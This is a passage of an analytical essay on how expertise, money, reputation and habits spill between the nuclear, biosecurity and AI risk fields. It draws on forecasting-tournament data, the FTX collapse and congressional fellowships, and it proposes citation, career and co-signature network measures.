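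The nuclear results are the most useful for judging transfer, because the Forecasting Research Institute reported experts on nuclear weapons separately from experts on other things:

| Group | Number answering on catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Nuclear extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 13 | 8% | 0.55% |
| Experts on other specific risks | 45 | 8% | 0.19% |
| General existential-risk experts | 15 | 7.24% | 0.7% |
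| Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% |
| College graduates in a separate survey | 478 | 10% | 2% |

Nuclear specialists and other experts gave the same median forecast for nuclear catastrophe. Biologists may be able to judge nuclear risk about as well as nuclear specialists can, or neither may have much evidence to rely on. Participants may also have copied one another, since these forecasts come from the end of the tournament. The group of thirteen is small, too.

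Forecasts of extinction varied more widely. The Institute suspects that the two main groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Nuclear winter depends on how soot affects sunlight and crops, so an expert on launch procedures has to rely on climate scientists. Some forecasters did so reluctantly, remarking that much of the research came from people who had campaigned for arms control. They also disagreed about whether to count zero, one or two relevant past events, and one team noted that this choice alone could change the estimate tenfold.

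The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The gap in percentage points is much wider than for nuclear extinction, but the ratio is nearly the same, at about eight to one for AI and seven to one for nuclear. Biology is harder to compare. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* explains that the main tournament had no question on extinction from pathogens because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

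### Worry that travels with the person

People who gave a high estimate for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. A general feeling about how fragile the world is would cause this, and so would belonging to a community that worries about all of these dangers, but detailed knowledge of a single field would not. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Some of the correlation may be reasonable, since anyone who expects very capable AI should also expect it to help people who want to make a pathogen.

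This matters for endorsements, because a nuclear specialist's alarm about AI may partly reflect a general readiness to expect disaster that they had before reading anything about AI. The tournament's experts had also chosen to spend months arguing about existential risk, and 51 per cent of them dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters, so those who stayed may not be typical of their fields.

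In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite months of argument and payments for persuasion. They find this less puzzling if people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed and had no prospect of being proved wrong soon. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

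The format may partly explain why views moved so little. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week. But the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for the sources of their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent, and again neither group's estimate moved much.

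The wording of a question can affect estimates more than expertise does. When the Institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude. One of its employees thought that wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, which seems likely, but the tournament didn't test it.

### The check in 2025

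By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 short- and long-run questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI:

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
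| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On AI, the experts' average of 24.6 per cent was two and a half times the superforecasters' 9.7 per cent, so knowing the subject seems to have helped. In climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both subjects seem to have expected faster change than superforecasters did, which may be why they did better only on AI.

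Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, well within chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So skill at short-term forecasting carries over from one subject to another, at least for people who have practised it. The skill was modest here, because individual forecasters failed to beat either a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than choosing one group of participants over another could have.

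### What this implies about 2100

The people who did well on the short-term questions disagreed about the long-term ones. The Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy so far and estimates of the various risks by 2100, so a good record up to 2025 is no reason to prefer higher or lower estimates of risk.

Waiting won't help much either. Suppose that the yearly risk of extinction is constant, and compare the experts' 6 per cent by 2100 with the superforecasters' 1 per cent. If humanity is still here in 2050, 28 of the 78 years will have passed, and the evidence in favour of the superforecasters will be:

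0.99^(28/78) / 0.94^(28/78) ≈ 1.02

A ratio of 1.02 should hardly change anyone's view. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on this subject is slow and that there are few good proxies for the outcomes people care about.

Intermediate events can provide more evidence. The mathematics results are a good reason to discount a low estimate of AI risk that assumed AI would improve slowly, but they don't help judge whether very capable AI would be dangerous, which some sceptics doubt for other reasons. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

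### The Lancet Commission's ranking

Drawing on people from many fields is one way to avoid relying on someone who is judging matters outside their own. The medical journal *The Lancet* appeared to do this when its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health published a ranking of 17 threats in October 2026. The Commission's 37 members have expertise in health, economics, security and technology, according to the Euronews article *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026). The ranking places nuclear war followed by famine and the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons, at the top because they could cause extinction.

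The Commission modelled 15 of the threats on its list and used other methods for the rest. For each of the 15, its researchers forecast the years of healthy life that people would lose between 2025 and 2100 in a good and a bad future, and took the difference as the loss that policy could prevent. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that each of these threats exceeded one billion such years, roughly the toll of two Covid-19 pandemics, and that obesity came first with 23.1 billion. The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely this century, and mirror life (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules) as too early to quantify.

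That method doesn't work for extinction, which has no past cases to model. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the Commission's odds to the 2022 tournament. The Commission's figures for extinction from AI, 0.4 per cent from superforecasters and 3 per cent from AI specialists, come from the tournament. Neither Anderson nor Dockrill mentions a poll of the 37 members. Someone who cites both the tournament and the Commission as evidence that AI might cause extinction is therefore counting the same forecasts twice.

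The borrowed figures fit the Commission's category imperfectly, because the tournament asked about extinction from AI by any route, including loss of control, while the category is malicious use. The forecasts also date from October 2022, before the AI progress that both groups underestimated. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for the next decade alone.

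The ranking depends heavily on which group one believes. Suppose extinction cost 8 billion people 40 healthy years each:

expected loss = probability × 8 billion × 40 years

This comes to about 1.3 billion years using the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent, barely over the Commission's threshold, and 9.6 billion using the specialists' 3 per cent, still well below the figure for obesity. Malicious AI ranks above obesity only if extinction is worse than the total loss of the lives it ends, for instance because it prevents all future lives. Many people think it is, but that is a moral judgement that expertise in medicine or security doesn't settle.

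### When to believe the visitor

The best-supported kind of transfer is also the narrowest. Weapons scientists are credible on AI when the question is really about weapons, as it was for the NNSA. General forecasting skill also transfers, with the large reservation that practised forecasters made less accurate predictions about AI than specialists did. Negotiating methods probably transfer, though the evidence comes from students. We can only assume that a career in arms control teaches someone how governments will handle AI, but this is reasonable where the same officials are in charge.

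No evidence shows that experience with nuclear risk makes anyone better at estimating the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. The tournament didn't show that AI specialists are good at it either, so a minister has no proven expert to consult on that estimate. The minister can still ask a former inspector whether a proposed inspection would detect cheating, and should give the answer more weight than the inspector's signature on a warning about extinction.

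## Harm one field can do to another

Critics of the AI risk field have complained for years that it draws a lot of attention away from harm that AI is already causing. For example, a minister who spends an afternoon on the risk of extinction can't spend it on chatbots that give teenagers dangerous advice.

### Competition for attention

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum. Two months later, Muldowney (2026), in *AI apocalypse now?*, made the same complaint about AI's contribution to climate change and its use in choosing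 military targets. But Muldowney also reported that local opposition delayed or blocked at least 45 data-centre projects between April and June, so years of talk about extinction had evidently not stopped people from organising against a harm they could see.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines step by step the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Critics who say this talk increases hype and investment, for instance, would have to show that the increase happened, that the talk caused it, and that it drew attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people worry more about extinction. The article concedes that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well distract people, but they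 could do that without mentioning extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals. Through an online survey platform, they recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

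Participants who read headlines about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They also rated it as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, the smaller rise could not be distinguished from chance. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen.

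One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after the same correction. In the larger third study the rating was 0.11 points higher, with a P value of 0.45, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.755 standard errors:

standard error ≈ 0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146

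95% range ≈ 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ −0.18 to 0.40

A drop as large as the one in the second study is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes more broadly that worries about AI usually add to one another. It also notes that Hoes used the dismissive phrase "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results, so bias in favour of the AI risk field is unlikely to explain them.

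The main limit of these experiments is that participants can give every danger a ten, whereas editors and committee chairs have to prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators as open questions. The evidence from governments' own choices is mixed. Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 lasted two days, so it had to leave subjects out. It concentrated on the most advanced models, and more than 100 unions, campaign groups and experts protested that it had sidelined the workers and communities AI affected most. Two days before it opened, President Biden signed an executive order that was long enough to cover both kinds of concern. It required developers to report safety tests of very powerful models and also addressed discrimination and jobs.

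Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on warnings about nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) screened 18,505 records for *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* and found 256 suitable articles on how people have responded to nuclear weapons since the Cold War. They describe much of this work as scattered, one-off studies without a coherent research community.

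The nearest evidence comes from Covid-19 and climate change. Some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new threat leaves less concern for old ones. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen. Sisco (2020) found that as Covid-19 cases rose, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but worried more about both. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

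Attention seems more limited than worry, but a new subject doesn't always take attention from older ones. Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, analyzed 645.5 million reposts on the social network Bluesky from before and after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States in February 2026. Of the users whose conflict-related reposts had mostly been about Ukraine, nearly half switched to mostly Iran. But attention to Israel and Palestine rose along with attention to the new war, because many people followed both. Some users returned to their old interests within months.

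If catastrophic risks compete in the same way, a story about AI helping to design a pathogen might interest readers in biosecurity, while a story about AI and jobs might displace one about missile treaties. But a grant-maker with a fixed budget has less money for nuclear work after funding AI work, whatever its staff worry about.

### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Bankman-Fried had funded work on both pandemics and AI, so the scandal damaged both fields although it began outside them. Howcroft (2023) reports in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that the FTX Future Fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022. The fund's staff resigned when FTX failed and warned that the fund would probably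 not honour its outstanding promises.

One of those promises was of $158,000 to Korbinian Kettnaker, who had just started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money, and he left the next day. American bankruptcy law can also force people who have already received grants to return payments from the 90 days before a filing. About a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million contacted one lawyer.

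In biosecurity, Fortune (2022) reported that the news organisation ProPublica had a $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation for reporting on pandemics and bioterrorism. ProPublica (2022) announced that it would return the $1.6 million it had received and continue the work with other money. 1Day Sooner, a charity working on pandemic preparedness, held $350,000 unspent. Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire* reported that the charity had already spent an earlier $25,000 from a company named in the bankruptcy.

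The sums in AI were larger but very uneven. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a *New York Times* estimate that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, which the bankruptcy estate could sell. That leaves roughly $30 million for the others, a little over $400,000 each on average. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million, and Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that the estate was considering whether it could recover the money. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruist organisations, said in *EV updates* that it had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it received from FTX in 2022.

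The best evidence on trust comes from inside effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people who responded in December 2022. They recalled being about half a point more satisfied with the community, on a ten-point scale, before FTX collapsed. About 31 per cent had lost substantial trust in its public figures or leaders, and 38 per cent were less likely to associate themselves with it publicly. Only 25 per cent said the crisis had given them concerns about its principles. Respondents who prioritised AI, biosecurity and other long-term risks were less troubled than those who prioritised poverty. These figures exclude people who had already left the community.

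A smaller survey a year later found average satisfaction slightly lower again, at 6.77 compared with 6.99. *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) also reports that 31 per cent of respondents had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting the movement's ideas or projects. Dropping the name may protect a project from the scandal, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see who is behind the project.

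The wider public hardly connected FTX's collapse with effective altruism. A comment under *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* cites a survey in which only 233 people had come across effective altruism, and 18 of them mentioned FTX or its founder. Officials matter more to AI and biosecurity policy than the public does, and nobody seems to have surveyed them. Six months after the collapse, the Center for AI Safety persuaded the heads of three leading AI companies to sign its statement on extinction, so its link to FTX can't have destroyed its credibility. Who declined to sign, and why, is unknown.

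An honest mistake can also damage a reputation in more than one field. In January 1991 Carl Sagan, the astronomer who had made nuclear winter famous, warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate far beyond the Gulf. The smoke stayed too low to have that effect. Ever since, critics have used the failed forecast to argue against nuclear winter, although burning cities could send soot much higher than the burning wells did.

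### Habits of secrecy and rivalry

A field can also adopt habits from another field that suit it badly. American law treats nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them. In the late 1970s Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency, wanted comparable authority over research on codes. Martin Hellman, who signed the 2023 statement on AI, was one of the academics whose work worried the agency. Congress never granted it that authority, and researchers instead accepted a voluntary review of their papers. Hellman's published methods later protected ordinary internet traffic, but a rule designed for nuclear weapons might have kept them from the people who most needed them.

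AI companies now withhold much information on grounds of safety. OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4 omitted the model's size and how the company trained it, citing both safety and competition. Readers can't tell how much each reason counted, which is one danger of letting a company use the language of weapons secrecy. Biosecurity has the same problem, though with less commercial temptation. The 2022 forecasting tournament left out extinction from pathogens as too sensitive, so the field lacks an estimate that might have helped it set priorities. There is a good argument for withholding a recipe for a pathogen, since nobody can recall it once it is online, but this is a poor reason to withhold a probability or the results of a safety test.

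Nuclear history also provides a story about rivalry, in which Americans twice raced an opponent who was much further behind than they thought. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project to beat Germany to the bomb. When intelligence showed in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, and almost everyone else stayed. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles.

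Leopold Aschenbrenner, who resigned from the Future Fund staff, later worked at OpenAI and in June 2024 published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. It argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China and would end up with a government AI project comparable to the Manhattan Project. Five months later a congressional commission recommended something very similar. The rivalry was already under way by then. China had announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Washington had restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. Even if Aschenbrenner carried a dangerous framing from philanthropy into policy, that framing didn't start the rivalry. The nuclear analogy may still make matters worse by suggesting that there is a single finish line and that whoever crosses it first is safe.

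### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places specialists in AI and biotechnology, some of whom work on biosecurity. Critics told Politico that this network was pushing Congress to focus on distant catastrophes rather than on rules that would constrain companies now. Some also feared that licences for advanced models, which several senators favoured, would protect the largest developers from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

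The funder replied that Horizon ran its programme independently. Horizon says it takes no positions on policy, and the offices that host fellows choose them and direct their work. This answers the charge that a donor was instructing congressional staff, but it doesn't fully address the concern about the agenda, because a donor who supports people already worried about catastrophe doesn't need to instruct them.

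Outside funders were also supporting people with other views. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were funding AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific society. Removing Horizon's fellows would therefore have left Congress with less expertise, and more of the remaining expertise would have depended on the industry. Congress became dependent on such help in 1995, when it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment. Politico established who was paying and where the fellows worked, but did not show that they changed any bill.

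Political spending doesn't reliably win support for an agenda. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog, a pandemic group that Bankman-Fried mainly financed spent about $500,000 on a proposal to raise Denver's cannabis tax to fund pandemic research. Voters rejected it in 2021. The next year, a political committee with Bankman-Fried's money spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former AI policy researcher who ran for Congress in Oregon on preventing pandemics. Rivals attacked the crypto money, and Flynn lost the primary by a wide margin.

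### Bait and switch

Outsiders have most reason to feel misled when someone works on one danger mainly to gain standing for another. A student might join a campaign against nuclear weapons and find that its organisers hope to steer members towards AI. Gleiberman makes a version of this charge against effective altruism as a whole. Aird suggested in *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* that recruitment is acceptable as an additional goal if the people behind the project would be comfortable telling the public about it.

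Openness answers the charge of deception when the people affected learn of the other purpose early enough to refuse to join, hire or donate. Being willing to tell them isn't enough. Aird and Aldred both published their reasoning on a forum that effective altruists read, but a disarmament charity interviewing a young applicant would probably never see it. The Arms Control Negotiation Academy's new material on AI meets this standard easily, since anyone taking the course can see the curriculum. A project that drops the name "effective altruism" to avoid questions about FTX does worse, even if its work is excellent.

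Being open about the motive doesn't make the work useful. Aird also feared that nuclear projects with this motive could look unprincipled or wasteful to the people the movement wanted to attract, and could teach its members to seek power in convoluted ways rather than say what they think. A nuclear organisation can reasonably ask whether a project would be worth doing if AI didn't exist. If it would, an analyst's plan to move to AI policy in five years is ordinary ambition, and the employer can decide whether five years is long enough.

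## Counting spillovers in citations, careers and signatures

Nobody seems to count how many analysts leave nuclear organisations for AI policy, so a nuclear organisation can't look up the usual rate to estimate how many of its own will leave within five years. Most evidence on the other two channels also consists of memorable cases. Public records would allow a count for all three. Reference lists contain traces of policy knowledge, biographies record people's moves, and signatory lists and hearing transcripts record endorsements.

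### Citations

OpenAlex, a free database of research publications, lists the works that each publication cites. To measure how much AI policy draws on nuclear policy, a researcher collects a year's AI policy papers, marks every reference to a nuclear work and compares the total with what chance would produce. The result is the cross-field ratio:

cross-field ratio = observed share of references to the source field / share expected by chance

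Suppose the papers contain 1,000 references, of which 60 are to nuclear works. If nuclear works make up 2 per cent of everything these papers might have cited, chance would produce 20 such references:

(60 / 1,000) / (20 / 1,000) = 3

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI policy researchers cite nuclear works about as often as they would by picking references at random. The expected share is hard to estimate because the nuclear literature goes back eighty years and researchers mostly cite recent work. Counting every nuclear publication since 1945 equally would make the expected share too high and the ratio too low. It's better to weight each year's publications by how often AI policy papers cite work of that age.

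*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar measure, the "Observed-to-Expected Citation Ratio", on 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences. It compares subfields of AI, such as computer vision and language processing, rather than risk fields. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) compares language-processing research with 23 other fields and scores outgoing and incoming citations separately. Citations between risk fields also need to be scored separately by direction, because nuclear references in AI papers suggest a spillover into AI, while AI references in nuclear papers suggest a spillover the other way.

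A high ratio can depend on very few papers. If 40 of the 60 nuclear references came from one long review with 100 references, the other papers would have 20 nuclear references out of 900. Since 18 would be expected by chance, their ratio would be only 1.1. Recalculating the ratio with each paper left out in turn would reveal this.

The main error in counting citations is to treat them all alike. A simple count gives equal weight to an AI paper that adapts an inspection procedure, one that mentions Hiroshima in its opening sentence, and one that cites LaRoche and Panda to explain why the nuclear comparison fails. Someone therefore has to read a random sample of perhaps 200 citations and note which ones borrow something specific. The 43 works in Hatz's review would be good for practising this, but not for calculating the share of citations that do so, because Hatz chose them for drawing on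 the nuclear domain.

### Matched controls

Economists faced a similar problem when they used patent citations to test whether knowledge spreads more easily over short distances. Inventors in the same industry often live near each other. If half of all new semiconductor technology came from Korea, about half of the citations to Korean semiconductor patents would probably come from Korea too, even if distance had no effect on how ideas spread.

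Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, dealt with this by using controls. For each patent that cited an earlier one, they found another patent of similar date and technology that didn't cite it. They then compared how often each kind came from the same place as the earlier patent:

local effect = share of citing patents from the same place − share of control patents from the same place

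Citing patents were more likely than the controls to come from the same country, state and metropolitan area.

In 2005 Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean objected that the technology classes were too broad, so a control patent could differ a lot from the citing patent it was supposed to match. When they matched patents in much narrower classes, the local effect within the United States disappeared. In *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (2019), Kwon, Lee and colleagues tested four levels of matching on far larger samples. For 44,016 patents from 1976, the effect within the country disappeared again under the strictest matching. For patents from 1986, 1996 and 2006, it was significant at every level, and it grew over time. Thompson and Fox-Kean were therefore right to warn about loose matching, but their result didn't refute the general idea.

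To adapt the method to risk fields, a researcher can match the cited works instead of the citing ones. Each nuclear work gets a partner on, say, aviation safety, from the same year and the same kind of publisher, on a similar problem such as inspection, and with a similar number of earlier citations from outside AI. The researcher then counts how many works in each group AI policy papers cite. Suppose that over ten years they cite 30 of 200 nuclear works and 12 of the 200 aviation works:

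difference = 15% − 6% = 9 percentage points

standard error = √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 3 points

The true difference would then probably be between 3 and 15 points. This comparison also partly answers Ring-Ramirez and Earl's complaint about researchers who study only the pair of movements they already expect to be connected. If the aviation works were cited as often as the nuclear ones, the citations would give no reason to think that the nuclear field had a special influence on AI policy.

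Close matches may be scarce. Kwon and colleagues first looked for a control patent dated within one month of the citing patent, then within three months, then six, and recorded a blank if they still found none. A study of the IAEA's rules on plutonium might have no counterpart in aviation. Leaving such works out makes the comparison fairer but excludes the most distinctive nuclear knowledge, which may be what AI researchers most want.

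The original design could also help test whether knowledge needs people to carry it, as the reviewer of Aird's draft suspected. A researcher would pair each AI paper that cites nuclear work with one on the same subject that cites none. If the citing papers came much more often from organisations that also employ nuclear specialists, the suspicion would look more plausible.

### Studies of existential-risk research

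Nobody seems to have published a cross-field ratio for nuclear and AI policy. The closest study is a review of the whole literature by Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched OpenAlex in July 2024 for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They then grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, a method that treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. A reference that many documents share counts for less:

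contribution of a shared reference = 1 / number of documents citing it

When two documents cite the same source, it adds 1/n to the link between them, where n is the number of documents that cite it. If 200 documents cite *The Precipice*, it adds 1/200 to the link between any two of them, while an obscure report on warhead inspection that only two documents cite adds 1/2.

Jehn and colleagues removed unconnected and irrelevant documents, which left 1,105 in ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics and emerging biotechnologies. AI usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, and nearly all the other clusters discuss it to some extent. The strongest links join the field's founding texts to the AI cluster and to the climate cluster. All ten clusters share some references, though sometimes very few.

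Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, and most research on it is not connected to the rest. Jehn and colleagues think this is because nuclear research was an established subject long before anyone used the two search terms. A paper on missile inspections that contained neither term would not have appeared in the search results, even if AI researchers cited it constantly. The missing cluster is therefore good evidence that nuclear specialists use a different vocabulary, but much weaker evidence that other fields ignore them. The results also depend heavily on which documents are searched. In a study of the UN's digital library that Jehn and colleagues mention, 69 per cent of the references to existential hazards concerned nuclear war.

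Bibliographic coupling has no direction, so it can't show which of two clusters influenced the other. About half the documents the search found had little or no overlap with the main group, in some cases because OpenAlex had wrong or missing reference lists. The database also misses much technical work on AI safety, which researchers often post on forums.

In 2020 the number of new documents on pandemics rose, while the number in every other cluster stayed level or fell. This suggests that researchers may have put their usual work aside to study Covid-19, but a count of documents can't show whether the same people wrote about both subjects.

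The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) is a bibliography from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024), a reprint of a 2020 article, describes how the team built it. They searched Scopus, a commercial database, for phrases such as "human extinction" and "end of the world", and 51 volunteers judged 10,001 of the results from titles and abstracts. Of these, 2,313 seemed relevant to at least one volunteer.

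TERRA shows how uncertain the boundary of the subject is, though it doesn't measure links between risks. Two or more volunteers judged each of 5,961 of the publications. A bibliography that required one vote would have included 1,722 of these, and one that required two votes would have included 628. Agreement was highest for biotechnology, at 74 per cent, compared with an average of 56 per cent for publications that anyone had marked as relevant. For war and terrorism it was no better than average, so the number of nuclear works in such a bibliography depends a good deal on who judges them.

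### A table of careers

Staff pages, conference biographies and professional networking sites contain most of what a researcher needs to count moves between fields. The important step is to choose the people before finding out what happened to them. Archived web pages make this possible. For example, a researcher could list everyone who worked in January 2021 at a fixed set of nuclear, biological and AI organisations, then look up each person's job in January 2026. An invented result might look like this:

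| Field in 2021 | Nuclear in 2026 | Biological in 2026 | AI in 2026 | Elsewhere or retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 280 | 8 | 20 | 92 | 400 |
| Biological | 3 | 225 | 12 | 60 | 300 |
| AI | 2 | 4 | 160 | 34 | 200 |

Here 20 of the 400 nuclear staff, or 5 per cent, have moved to AI. If the AI organisations have grown to 800 people, those 20 make up only 2.5 per cent of their staff. The first percentage matters to a nuclear organisation worried about losing people, and the second to anyone who thinks of nuclear policy as a training ground. A researcher using the second percentage should also record how many of the 800 came from cybersecurity, trade policy and other subjects, for comparison.

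Starting from well-known movers gives a very different answer. In the invented table, 120 people left the nuclear field, and 20 of them, or 17 per cent, went to AI. Suppose that news articles and public profiles mention ten of those 20, because AI is in the news, but only four of the other 100, who retired or went to places like banks and biology institutes. A researcher using this coverage would find 14 leavers, ten of them now in AI, and conclude that 71 per cent of departing nuclear experts go to AI. The coverage would also favour people who did well after moving, so the move would look more common and more rewarding than it was. Collecting more profiles of the same kind wouldn't correct this bias.

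Even with a fixed starting list, the main source of error is losing track of people. Someone who joins an AI company usually updates an online profile, while someone who retires or takes secret government work may leave no trace online. The researcher should report the missing people separately instead of assuming that they resemble the rest. If 30 of the 92 people in the "elsewhere or retired" column were untraceable, between 20 and 50 of the 400 could have gone to AI, or 5 to 12.5 per cent.

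Job titles also don't show partial moves. Recording the subjects of each person's publications and projects every year would catch some of these, and someone who splits the week equally between two fields could count as half a move. Publication databases can't detect every move automatically. OpenAlex mostly records an author's university rather than the centre within it, so a move from a nuclear project to an AI project at Cambridge would leave the affiliation unchanged.

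### A network of signatures and testimony

For endorsements, the records are signatory lists, conference programmes and the witness lists of parliamentary hearings. A researcher turns them into a network by drawing a link between any two people who appeared on the same list. Large lists need special treatment. The 134,015 signatures that the Future of Life Institute counted would produce about nine billion links, nearly all of them between strangers. One solution is to make each link weaker as the event grows:

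link strength = sum over shared events of 1 / (number of participants − 1)

Two witnesses at a four-person hearing get a link with a weight of 1/3, and two people on a list of 301 signatories get one of 1/300. The researcher can then ignore weak links, say those below 1/20.

The next step is to label people as nuclear, AI or neither, and find the shortest chain of links between each nuclear specialist and each AI specialist. A person's bridge score is the share of these chains that pass through that person:

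bridge score = average over nuclear–AI pairs of (shortest chains through the person / all shortest chains)

The calculation leaves out pairs that include the person being scored. For example, four nuclear and four AI specialists might have met only within their own groups, while a Senate adviser and a retired diplomat have each sat on small panels with all eight. Each of the 16 nuclear–AI pairs has two equally short chains, one through the adviser and one through the diplomat, so both score 0.5. If the diplomat stops attending, the adviser's score rises to 1. That rise would be a warning sign, because nothing would connect the groups if the adviser left too.

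In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) applied this kind of measure to two communities within AI. They took 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and linked people who had written papers together. Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the communities. Of all links, 83.1 per cent were within one community, and this rose to 90.7 per cent when they removed the 400 best-connected authors.

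Chance would produce plenty of ties within each group as well. The network had 1,233 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords and 1,003 who matched only ethics keywords. If these people had paired off at random, the share of ties between the groups would have been:

2 × (1,233 / 2,236) × (1,003 / 2,236) ≈ 49%

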